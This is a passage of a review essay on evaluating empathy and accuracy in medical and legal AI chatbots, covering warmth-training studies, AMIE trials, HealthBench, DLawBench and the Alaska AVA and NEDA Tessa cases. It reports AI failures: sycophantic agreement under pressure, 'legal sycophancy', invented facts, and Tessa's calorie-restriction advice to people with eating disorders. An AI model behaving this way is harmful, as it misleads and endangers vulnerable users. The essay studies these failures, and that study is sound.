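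Some of their own results suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy. When they changed only the prompt, the warm instructions used by Ibrahim and colleagues cut GPT-4o mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62% and Llama 8B's score on a medical reasoning test from 43% to 22%. Training data cannot explain these drops, because no training took place. But the same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, so the effect depends heavily on the task. A prompt that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave GPT-4o mini its best TriviaQA score.

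Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples more similar to the tests. Most of the losses in accuracy disappeared, but honesty still fell. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%. For all three models, versions that learned to vary their tone by task scored higher than the uniformly warm ones.

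They also criticize SocioT Warmth, which matched people's choice of the more empathetic reply in only 31% of pairs. Graders using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's choice in 78% and 80%. This is a good reason not to measure empathy with SocioT Warmth. It is a weaker objection to the *Nature* study, which was about warmth and had human ratings to confirm that the models had become warmer.

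Shi and colleagues ran their training experiments on models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and warn that larger ones may behave differently. *FIGS* (2026) offers some evidence from newer models, which were prompted to show warmth in proportion to what the user had disclosed and to hold their position under pressure. Sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models failed to give suitable validation in at most 2 of 110 samples, so warmth and honesty can evidently coexist to a large extent. A prompt with similar rules but a neutral tone reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points across four models, but they then failed to give suitable validation in 8% to 42% of samples.

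### Having a model edit a doctor's reply

All these studies asked a model to supply both the facts and the tone. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, January 2026), a doctor supplied the facts and a model edited the tone. The study used 163 messages from patients who had undergone surgery for prostate cancer, along with their doctors' replies, which averaged 66 words.

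Four models edited the replies using a simple prompt to make them more empathetic while preserving their meaning and style. The researchers also wrote a refined prompt with stricter rules: no new medical facts, advice, follow-up suggestions or false reassurance, and roughly the same length as the original.

The researchers built 3EM-Ranker to compare empathy. It shows a model grader the patient's question and two replies, and the grader chooses the more empathetic reply or calls them equal, an option missing from an earlier version. Three prostate cancer patients made the same kind of choice. The new version's agreement with them was 0.57 with Qwen3 as the grader and 0.55 with Llama 3, compared with 0.23 reported for the old version. But the patients compared only physicians' replies with a model's, so this check gives little evidence of how well the ranker can separate two edited replies.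 The prompt also did not define empathy.

The fact check, called the MedFactChecking Score, works in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash splits each reply into separate medical facts, leaving out expressions of sympathy. It then checks whether the edited reply supports each of the doctor's facts, and whether the doctor's reply supports each fact in the edited one:

recall = doctor's facts that the edited reply supports ÷ all facts in the doctor's reply

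precision = edited reply's facts that the doctor's reply supports ÷ all facts in the edited reply

Suppose a doctor writes, "You can cycle again after six weeks. Start with short rides. Stop if you see blood in your urine." This contains four facts: cycling is allowed, the wait is six weeks, the first rides should be short, and blood means stop. A model changes it to "I know how much you miss your bike. You can cycle again after six weeks. Start with short rides, and a softer saddle may help." The edit keeps three of the doctor's four facts, so recall is 75%. Three of the four facts in the edit come from the doctor, so precision is also 75%. Losing the warning is much more serious than adding the saddle advice, but both errors lower the scores equally.

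The physicians' replies contained 934 facts in total. With the simple prompt, the results were:

| Editing model | Doctor's facts kept | Facts in edited replies | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.5% | 1,194 | 113 (9.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 79.6% | 1,230 | 260 (21.1%) |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 1,373 | 320 (23.3%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.7% | 1,429 | 355 (24.8%) |

Gemini did best, but it also did the checking and may have been more likely to accept its own rewording. The other three models added the most unsupported material to short replies, which they seem to have treated as incomplete.

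Two urologists reviewed the 163 replies that Llama had edited and found possible errors or fabrications in 32. The most common problem, in 13 replies, was a follow-up recommendation that the doctor had not made. The automated check caught 29 of the 32 problems. It also raised false alarms. Human checkers confirmed only 73% of the facts it marked as lost and 84% of those it marked as new.

### Why tighter instructions kept more facts

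Luo and colleagues compared both kinds of editing with replies that Gemini wrote from the patient's question alone. They used only the 14 questions that a reader could answer without the patient's records. The last column gives the Qwen3 grader's preferences.

| Reply | Recall | Precision | Judged more empathetic than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own | 39% | 40% | the simple edit in 71% of pairs |
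| Simple edit | 95% | 89% | the refined edit in 71% of pairs |
| Refined edit | 99% | 93% | the doctor's reply in 57% of pairs |

The low scores for Gemini's own replies show only that a patient would have received largely different information than the doctor gave. They do not mean that 60% of the replies' facts were wrong, because Gemini had not seen the doctor's answer and could have given sound advice that the doctor left out.

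The refined prompt kept more facts because it banned most of the changes the urologists had objected to. Those changes can also make a reply seem caring. Suggesting a follow-up visit shows concern, reassurance is comforting, and a longer message looks as if someone took time over it. The refined prompt let the model add little more than a few words of understanding.

Changing "empathic" to "extreme empathic" in the simple prompt lowered Gemini's precision from 91% to 78% and left recall about the same. Gemini still included what the doctor had said, but added more medical claims of its own.

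The refined prompt's loss of empathy is less certain than its gain in factual accuracy. On all 163 messages, the Llama 3 grader preferred Gemini's simple edits to its refined ones by 65% to 28%, but the Qwen3 grader slightly preferred the refined ones, by 28% to 17%, and rated most of the others as ties. Both graders rated the refined edits more empathetic than the doctors' replies in over 90% of cases. A clinic could therefore get most of the improvement in tone with the stricter, refined prompt.

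### What the two designs mean for a working assistant

The warm models in the *Nature* study had to recall the facts themselves, and only the researchers' test could reveal an error. In the editing study, a doctor with access to the patient's records supplied the facts, which matters because 149 of the 163 questions needed information from those records. A checker can also compare the warm version with the doctor's reply.

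The *Nature* study made its training data by having GPT-4o edit existing replies. Luo and colleagues found that models often add or drop facts when they edit for empathy, even if the prompt tells them to preserve the meaning. If some of GPT-4o's 3,667 rewrites had the same fault, the warm models may have learned to be inaccurate from those examples. This is speculative, because GPT-4o had stricter instructions than the simple prompt. A two-way fact check of the rewrites would test it directly.

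For a clinic, editing is the safer of the two designs if the doctor rereads the message before it goes out. Software could speed up this check by highlighting facts that the edit added or removed. But the doctor still has to write the first version, so the clinic gets kinder messages without saving any of the doctor's time. A faithful edit would also preserve any mistake the doctor made.

The developer of a public chatbot, which has no doctor's reply to edit, could have one model draft a plain answer and another adjust its tone, then compare the facts in the two versions. Neither study tested this, and the comparison would not catch errors already in the draft. The developer would also need to test the finished chatbot on free-text questions, including some from users who are sad or mistaken, because standard benchmarks would have missed most of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

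## Scored medical and legal consultations

Patients and clients rarely put everything that matters in one message. A doctor has to ask when the pain began, and a lawyer has to ask whether anyone signed anything. Tests of single replies don't measure this questioning, because the tester has already fixed what the patient or client says. In a scored consultation, how much the model learns depends partly on its questions, and its manner may affect how much the person will tell it.

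### An examination with actors

Medical schools test communication with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). A student meets a series of actors, each of whom has learned a case with symptoms, worries and details to reveal only if asked. The student has a fixed time with each actor, and examiners mark the conversation on a standard form. Because every student meets the same cases, the marks are easier to compare than marks from real appointments.

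In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, 2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues gave a version of this examination to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, and to 20 primary care physicians. The 159 cases came from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Actors played each case twice over live text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialists who rated the consultations knew which was which.

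The actors answered questions adapted from three sources. The patient questionnaire of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, covers topics such as politeness, listening and putting the patient at ease. PACES, a British examination of doctors' clinical skills, covers understanding and addressing the patient's concerns, showing empathy and maintaining the patient's welfare. The third source was a review of good practice in patient-centred communication. For each case, three specialist physicians also rated the conversation, diagnosis and treatment plan, and the researchers took their median rating.

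The actors scored AMIE significantly above the physicians on 25 of 26 questions, and the specialists did so on 30 of 32. Both groups gave AMIE higher marks for empathy. The actors' one exception was the question about acknowledging mistakes, which applied in only 46 cases. The specialists found no significant difference in avoiding made-up statements or in recommending escalation of the patient's care when appropriate.

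An actor who liked a conversation probably marked most of the form generously, so AMIE's score of 25 out of 26 is weaker evidence than 25 independent wins would be. AMIE also wrote significantly more than the physicians, which may have raised its marks for empathy. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by live chat and had two practice sessions, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated consultations in which a critic model commented on qualities including empathy.

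AMIE seems to have gathered about as much useful information from the actors as the physicians did, and to have earned its higher marks by interpreting that information better. When Tu and colleagues gave it the transcripts of the physicians' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and in both cases more accurate than the physicians'. The actors preferred AMIE's manner, but there is no sign that this led them to tell it more.

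The examination was not designed to detect unfair treatment. In a separate simulation where a model played the patient, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had poor English. This is a reason to vary the patients' backgrounds as well as their illnesses, as in the counterfactual tests of medical advice.

Google has since made the examination more realistic. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes a test in which each actor had three text consultations about the same case, usually about two days apart. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, August 2026) announced a study of simulated video consultations. Doctors are more used to video than to live chat, so using video removes one of the main objections to the *Nature* comparison.

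### The first patients in a clinic

Because actors are not worried about their own health, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. The study ran at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The results came out as a preprint in March 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version that October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

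Each patient had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they typed answers to AMIE's questions. AMIE summarized their answers, invited corrections and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and had to stop it if the patient asked, if the patient was at immediate risk of harming someone, if the chat caused serious distress, or if it could lead to clinical harm.

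Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those also kept their appointment. The supervisors never stopped a chat. This is a good result for a first trial, but 100 chats are too few to rule out uncommon problems. If 3% of all chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 100. The trial also excluded patients who were pregnant, needed emergency care or came about their mental health, so it provides little evidence about the conversations in which a careless sentence might do the most harm.

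The preprint describes three cases in which supervisors stepped in without stopping the chat. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats, and mentions one made-up statement.

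AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists and the doctors' lists about equally, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and open the medical record. They could also read AMIE's transcript, although in 16 of 60 survey responses the doctor had not had a chance to read it. In 33 of the other 44, the doctor found it helpful for preparing.

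Most of the patients' ratings were favourable, and in interviews with 20 patients, many described AMIE as empathetic and said that it made them feel understood. But physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four PACES questions that both groups answered, including the one on empathy. The patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

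Part of the gap between physicians and patients may come from how the scores were calculated. The physicians' score for each chat was the median of three ratings, which hides a single low rating, while each patient gave only one rating. Still, the direction of the gap fits a weakness of the Reddit studies, in which the raters had not asked the questions themselves. Someone reading a transcript can admire a well-phrased question from the system without having to decide whether to trust the system with the answer.

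The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients would have felt better or worse understood after chatting with a nurse or filling in a form. It also can't separate AMIE's effect from the effects of how the study was run, because patients knew that a physician was watching, received $25 to $50 for taking part, and rated the chat after the supervisor had discussed it with them and corrected any errors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

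The supervisors also said in interviews that AMIE might validate health anxiety too readily. A patient who fears a brain tumour may find a chatbot very understanding if it treats the fear as reasonable, but go home more frightened. If patients rate AMIE straight after the chat, it could score higher for doing this.

### Points for communication in HealthBench

Clinic trials are slow, and examinations with actors take a lot of organizing. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is much easier to run. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build its 5,000 health conversations and the rubrics for scoring them. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply.

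The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Communication criteria include whether the length, vocabulary and level of detail suit the reader. Context criteria cover whether the reply takes account of the user's situation and asks for missing information when the answer depends on it. A model grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and its judgments may differ from people's.

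HealthBench scores a reply with the same formula as *LexRubric*, dividing the points earned by the positive points available, and averages the scores over all conversations.

The reply to the woman with the incomplete mammogram, which was correct but technical and ignored her mother's death, shows how an accurate answer can lose points. An invented rubric in the style of HealthBench might score it like this:

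| Criterion | Heading | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the clinic needs more images | Accuracy | 8 | Yes |
| Conveys that most women called back do not have cancer | Accuracy | 7 | Yes |
| Asks how old her mother was at diagnosis | Context | 6 | No |
| Uses words that most patients know | Communication | 5 | No |
| Acknowledges her mother's death | Communication | 4 | No |
| Uses "malignancy" without explaining it | Communication | −3 | Yes |

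The positive points add up to 30. The reply contains no false statement, but it earns 8 + 7 − 3 = 12 points, or 40%. A version with the same facts in plain words and a sentence about her mother would earn 24 points, or 80%. It would also need to ask about the mother's age to get the remaining 6.

Because of how the criteria are weighted, a reply that ignored the mother's death would still score 26 out of 30, or 87%, if it met every other positive criterion and avoided the jargon. A reply can therefore score high overall despite a cold tone, so a clinic that cares about tone would need to look at the communication criteria separately.

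The 2025 survey reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the difference between average and worst-case scores is still worth reporting, because the one reply a patient gets may be much worse than average.

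HealthBench can give credit for a good question, but the user never answers it, so the model doesn't have to deal with a vague answer, notice that the patient has misunderstood, or find out whether the advice made sense to them.

### What happened when ordinary people used the models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine facing the problem at home. The participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

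Some participants talked to one of three models, all now old, before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table tracks the relevant conditions from the models' own answers to the participants' final answers.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
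|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models did worse in conversation partly because users left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users had little basis for choosing among them. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

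The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model, enough to raise a success rate of 34% to about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, and the people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

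The results from Bean and colleagues are relevant to the cognitive side of empathy, although the study did not measure empathy. This side includes noticing what a patient has not understood or thought to mention. A doctor who hears "I have a terrible headache" asks how suddenly it began. A model that gives a sympathetic, well-organized answer to the incomplete story may get high marks from a rater who sees only the transcript and so doesn't know what the patient left out.

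Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with real users, did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models told to act as patients. These simulated users got better results than the real participants, with less variation between users, and their scores were only weakly related to the real participants' scores.

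This is a problem for any test with simulated patients. A model that plays a patient probably describes symptoms more completely and in better order than most people do, and reads the advice more carefully. A trained actor may have the same fault to a lesser degree, though Bean and colleagues tested simulated users, not actors. Their human participants weren't ill either. They worked from a written scenario, which should have made the symptoms easier to report, but they also had less reason to try hard than someone in pain.

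The AMIE clinic trial suggests that better interviewing can prevent some of the losses. AMIE led the conversation, kept track of what it still needed to know, and checked its summary with the patient. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 90% of cases with real patients. But Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, not what patients believed after the chat, so their trial did not test whether patients would drop correct suggestions, as users did in Bean and colleagues' study. Simulated patients remain useful for finding faults and for comparing versions of a system cheaply. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, a clinic would also need to test it with some of its intended users, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

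### Legal clients who defer or hold back

Legal clients also leave things out, and they often have a theory about their case that the law does not support. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this, using 461 disputes from published court opinions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law. Twenty-five legal experts helped rewrite each dispute in two versions, one that states the client's beliefs in everyday language and one that states what the court found.

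A language model plays the client and knows only the client's version. The model under test plays the lawyer, and can send the client up to ten messages before it must write a memo analysing the case. A panel of model graders compares the conversation and the memo with both versions.

Suppose that the tenant who paid four days late tells the lawyer, "My landlord is fine with late rent." The court found that the landlord had accepted one late payment and had never agreed to change the lease. *DLawBench* would score this invented case on five measures:

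- Fact Coverage: does the memo include what the tenant believes about the landlord?
- Inquiry: did the lawyer ask the questions that experts listed, such as whether the landlord had put anything in writing?
- Fact Resolution: does the memo explain that accepting one late payment may not have changed the lease?
- Issue Resolution: does the memo deal with the legal points that decide the case, such as whether the landlord can end the lease?
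- Fidelity: does the memo avoid claims that the conversation does not support, such as a text message that the tenant never mentioned?

Zhang and colleagues average Fact Coverage and Inquiry into an information-gathering score, and the two Resolution measures into a legal-reasoning score. They keep Fidelity separate. The table gives results for six of the 26 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fact Coverage | Inquiry | Legal reasoning | Fidelity |
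|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.562 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.472 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.440 | 0.873 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.730 | 0.376 | 0.424 | 0.868 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.349 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest on legal reasoning but still missed many of the points the experts wanted. The models were much better at recording what clients told them than at asking what a lawyer should ask. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for law, came last.

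Advice can score high on Fidelity and still be wrong. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for Fact Coverage and a perfect 1 for Fidelity, but 0.1 for Fact Resolution and 0 for Issue Resolution. The client believed that the employer had underpaid wages, and the model built its memo on that belief without first establishing whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy. The client in such a case may well feel heard and then spend money on a claim that fails.

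### Results by type of client

The simulated client told each story in four styles. Cooperative clients answer fully. Dependent clients are friendly but unsure what matters, and defer to the lawyer. Withdrawn clients give short or evasive answers, and adversarial clients challenge the lawyer. Zhang and colleagues note that shame and fear can make real clients disclose less, but none of the styles is defined by anxiety alone.

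The models gathered less information from Dependent and Withdrawn clients than from Cooperative ones, and their legal reasoning was also worse. Adversarial clients had a much smaller effect. An argumentative client still supplies facts, but one who says "whatever you think is best" leaves the lawyer to work out what is missing.

In a case about a child's photo in an online report, a Withdrawn client gave evasive answers about whether the photo was masked and where the report came from. In its memo, Kimi K2.6 treated the photo as identifiable and the report as fabricated, although neither had been established. This overstated the client's case. The model scored 0 for both Fact Resolution and Issue Resolution.

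The facts of each case stay the same while the client's style changes, so this is also a kind of counterfactual test of fairness. Two people with equally good claims can get advice of different quality because one of them finds it hard to talk. Some loss of quality may be unavoidable with only ten messages. The ranking includes no human lawyers, so it's unclear whether they would do better with the same clients.

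The test measures what the lawyer learns from a reluctant client and how the lawyer uses it, but not how the client feels. Zhang and colleagues write that a model should question clients tactfully, but none of the five measures covers tact. A model that asked a victim of abuse a string of blunt questions about dates and documents could score well on Inquiry. A real client might stop replying, but the simulated client keeps answering in its assigned style.

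Zhang and colleagues checked the simulation. People who read unlabeled excerpts identified the client's style 96.9% of the time, and legal experts agreed with the graders on 95.5% of 422 rubric items. This is good evidence that the simulated clients keep to their roles, but it isn't evidence that real withdrawn clients behave the same way. The results of Bean and colleagues are a reason to doubt that simulated users can stand in for real ones.

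*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil cases from the first consultation to the appeal, with more detailed clients. Each client has a high, medium or low level of legal literacy, willingness to disclose, emotional stability and storytelling skill, which gives 81 combinations. On a ten-point scale, evaluators with a legal background gave the clients 8.96 for staying in role, while a model grader gave them 7.73. The two sets of scores were closer for the lawyers and judges. Zuo and colleagues explain that the human evaluators were more tolerant of clients who sounded legally informed, so some of the simulated clients may know more law than ordinary people.

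Those ratings covered whether clients acted in their own interests and could be told apart from lawyers and judges. The check on client styles in *DLawBench* was more specific. The ratings did not establish whether a client with low emotional stability comes across as distressed. Zuo and colleagues score the lawyer on eight abilities, none of which concerns how it responds to that distress.

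## Two public chatbots that did not suit their users

Real users often behave differently from the simulated clients that designers imagine. Two organizations learned this from chatbots meant for people in difficulty. The Alaska Court System's probate assistant offered sympathy that bereaved testers did not want. The US National Eating Disorders Association's (NEDA) chatbot gave ordinary dieting advice to people whom such advice could harm.

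### Alaska's probate assistant

When someone dies, a court may need to authorize a person to distribute the dead person's property. Many families go through this process, called probate, without a lawyer. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) is a free chatbot that explains the procedure, suggests court forms and links to the court's self-help pages. The court developed it with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts.

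AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of approved text for passages relevant to a user's question and a language model writes an answer based on them. Court staff built the store by turning official information into pairs of questions and answers, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a January 2025 webinar. If someone asked, "Do I need to go to court?", AVA would ask about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents involved. The Alaska Court System's current *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells users not to enter any personal or financial information, so they may be unsure how much they can safely answer.

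Retrieval gives a model good source material but does not stop it from adding to it. In early tests, AVA inferred legal principles that were wrong. It also referred to a law school in Alaska, which has none, according to a January 2026 NBC News report that Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* summarized. A grieving person seeking legal help would have found this plausible and might have wasted time looking for the school.

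The team had paid attention to tone from early on. Runyon (2025, *Chatbots for justice*) reported that the court and LawDroid were comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models on tone as well as accuracy, and praised AVA for balancing empathy with clear information. But testers who had lost someone said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss, so the team removed the condolences.

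A rating study can easily miss this complaint. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a template in models' replies that usually opens with an expression of sympathy, and raters who read one such reply to a stranger tend to like it. A bereaved person may have heard the same words from dozens of people, most of whom knew the person who died, so a chatbot's condolence adds little and delays the answer.

The evidence is the team's account of its testing, not a measured comparison. Some users might find an answer without condolences abrupt, but a reply can show understanding in other ways. If someone writes "My mom died and I don't know what to do", the chatbot could give one manageable first step and list the tasks that can wait.

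### What AVA's test questions covered

Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast on court administration, describes how the team tested AVA. Staff wrote 91 questions that court users might ask, put each one to AVA, and judged how accurately and clearly it answered. LawDroid then adjusted the system. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 questions for ongoing quality control.

The published lists don't quite match those numbers. In *AVA Test Questions* (Court Leader's Advantage, 2026), the long version has 89 numbered items, at least two of which are exact repeats, and the short version has 16. The difference hardly matters for judging AVA, but anyone repeating the test should know about it.

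The long list suits Alaska, with questions about fishing permits, shares in Alaska Native corporations, and relatives taking things from a house in the village of Ekuk while the personal representative (the person in charge of the estate) lives in Anchorage. Some questions differ by a single word, such as "How do I sell my mom's house?" and "How do I sell my dead mom's house?" The mother may be alive in the first question, so the pair can show whether AVA answers as if she had died.

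The longer list also contains messages that a probate assistant was not built to answer, including "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." A reply that AVA only covers probate would be accurate but would not tell a person in danger where to get help. None of these messages is on the short list. If a later update made AVA respond badly to a report of violence, the routine check would miss it, and staff would need to rerun the longer list to catch it.

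The team judged replies only on accuracy and clarity, so its questions did not measure whether a reply felt cold or intrusive. The objection to condolences came from people trying the chatbot. The question lists also contain no counterfactual pairs that change only who is asking, so they don't show whether AVA gives users with poor English the same help as fluent ones.

### A lower goal and a late launch

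The court had hoped that AVA could do much of what its self-help centre staff do for callers, but gave up that aim because AVA's answers were not reliable enough. The project was planned for three months and took well over a year. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts attributed this to "the due diligence that was required to get it right" in remarks to NBC News, which the State Justice Institute repeated in *NCSC's National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention*. Futurism treated the project as a case of lowered expectations. Both descriptions seem fair, since the tests exposed serious faults before the public could encounter them, and the final product was more modest than the court had wanted.

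The work also took a lot of staff time. In a follow-up article, Runyon says the team included the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and that a first project of this kind often takes about 30% of each member's time.

AVA opened to the public in January 2026. Butler (2026) reports in *When courts meet GenAI* that the court kept cautionary language even after careful testing, because no system can guarantee a perfect answer every time. The FAQ says that AVA may make mistakes and that users should check its answers against the linked pages. This advice is sensible, but people who turned to AVA because they found the court's pages hard to follow must still read them, and may not notice if AVA's answer leaves out a step.

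The court keeps transcripts and says it may let outside organizations audit the answers and publish a report. Its FAQ gives no figures for accuracy or satisfaction. By comparison, Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that the makers of Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, said its accuracy rose from 70% to 99% during development and that 79% of users who responded found it helpful. An auditor could check those figures.

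### Tessa's dieting advice

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and it originally followed scripts written by experts. According to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2023), AI features added later led Tessa to give weight-loss advice. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said it had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade and that its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have approved it.

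NEDA was closing its human helpline at the time. Its staff had been trying to form a union, and Tessa was about to become the main point of contact, according to The Washington Times (2023). This changed who was likely to use Tessa, because a prevention program mainly serves people at risk of an eating disorder, while many people who contact a helpline already have one.

Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in May 2023. By Maxwell's account in *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, the chatbot's first message said that recovery and sustainable weight loss could coexist, and it then recommended losing one to two pounds a week. The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) adds that Tessa told Maxwell to count calories and weigh herself weekly, and suggested where to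 buy skin calipers for measuring body fat.

Others got similar answers. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, posted screenshots in which Tessa gave the same weekly target. Jamie Drago, who worked for a treatment company, showed the Daily Dot a reply that recommended cutting 500 to 750 calories a day.

This is standard advice for many adults who want to lose weight. The numbers are also consistent, since by the usual rule of thumb a pound of fat stores about 3,500 calories, so cutting 500 calories a day would take off one pound a week. A doctor who graded the reply without knowing who had asked might give it full marks. But for someone recovering from an eating disorder, counting calories and measuring body fat can be part of the illness. The Register notes that safe recovery puts little or no focus on weight.

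People who posted screenshots online said that Tessa kept recommending dieting and calorie restriction even after being told that the user had an eating disorder (BBC News, 2023). Even without a disclosure, the name of the organization offering the chatbot strongly suggested that a user might have an eating disorder.

The evidence consists of screenshots and users' accounts, some from professionals who were deliberately testing Tessa. It does not show how often Tessa gave such advice or whether anyone became ill as a result. NEDA still took Tessa down within about a day of Maxwell's post. Fortune (2023) quotes NEDA's statement that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful".

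NEDA promised to fix "the bug and triggers". Drago thought the failure was more basic, since anyone could have foreseen that people who struggle with food would ask about dieting. In Drago's view, the makers should have blocked answers to those questions. That would have prevented the worst replies, but a bare refusal would not help someone who asks about dieting because their illness is getting worse. The chatbot would also need to explain why it won't set a calorie target and offer a way to reach a person.

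### Why a change of tone could not have fixed Tessa

Alaska's team could correct AVA's tone by deleting a sentence, because the legal information did not depend on it. Tessa's advice would have been just as harmful in warmer words. Telling a user "I'm so proud of you for working on your recovery" does not make a calorie target safe, and might make it more persuasive. Research on warmth training also suggests that a caring tone does not guarantee sound content.

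Tessa lacked the cognitive side of clinical empathy, which is understanding the person's situation. Its case also shows the limits of equal treatment as a goal. Suppose a tester sends a request for weight-loss advice twice, once with the words "I have an eating disorder" added. If both replies recommend the same calorie target, the chatbot would pass a simple counterfactual test that treats every difference as bias, even though the added detail is medically relevant and should change the answer. Pfohl and colleagues' rubric for paired questions allows for cases where the answers should differ.

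### Predicting when a health query calls for empathy

Most measures of empathy score a finished reply. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) try to decide beforehand whether a patient's message calls for empathy. Their Empathy Applicability Framework gives each message two labels, each either "applicable" or "not applicable".

One label is for emotional reactions, which are expressions of warmth or concern. These are applicable if the message shows severe negative emotion, implies distress, describes serious symptoms or expresses worry about a relative. The other label is for interpretations, in which the doctor shows an understanding of the patient's feelings or experience. These are applicable if, for example, the message shows distressing uncertainty, symptoms that affect the patient emotionally or difficult circumstances.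 Routine, hypothetical and purely factual questions normally get "not applicable" on both labels, which means the writer should give only information.

The answer to "Can I take vitamin D with milk?" would therefore need only facts. The woman with the incomplete mammogram would probably get "applicable" on both labels, because her mother's death suggests she is afraid even if she never says so.

The researchers developed the cues from 300 messages on two online medical services, HealthCareMagic and iCliniq. They then trained two annotators in Pakistan to apply the cues. One was a man with a computer science degree and the other was a woman with a master's in linguistics. Neither had clinical training. The researchers wanted the labels to reflect a patient's view, since doctors often miss emotional cues. After practising on 200 messages, the annotators separately labelled 1,296 more. GPT-4o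 labelled the same messages five times each, and the researchers used the majority label.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict the labels, to see whether software could learn the distinction. The table gives the share of correct or matching labels.

| Comparison | Emotional reactions | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|
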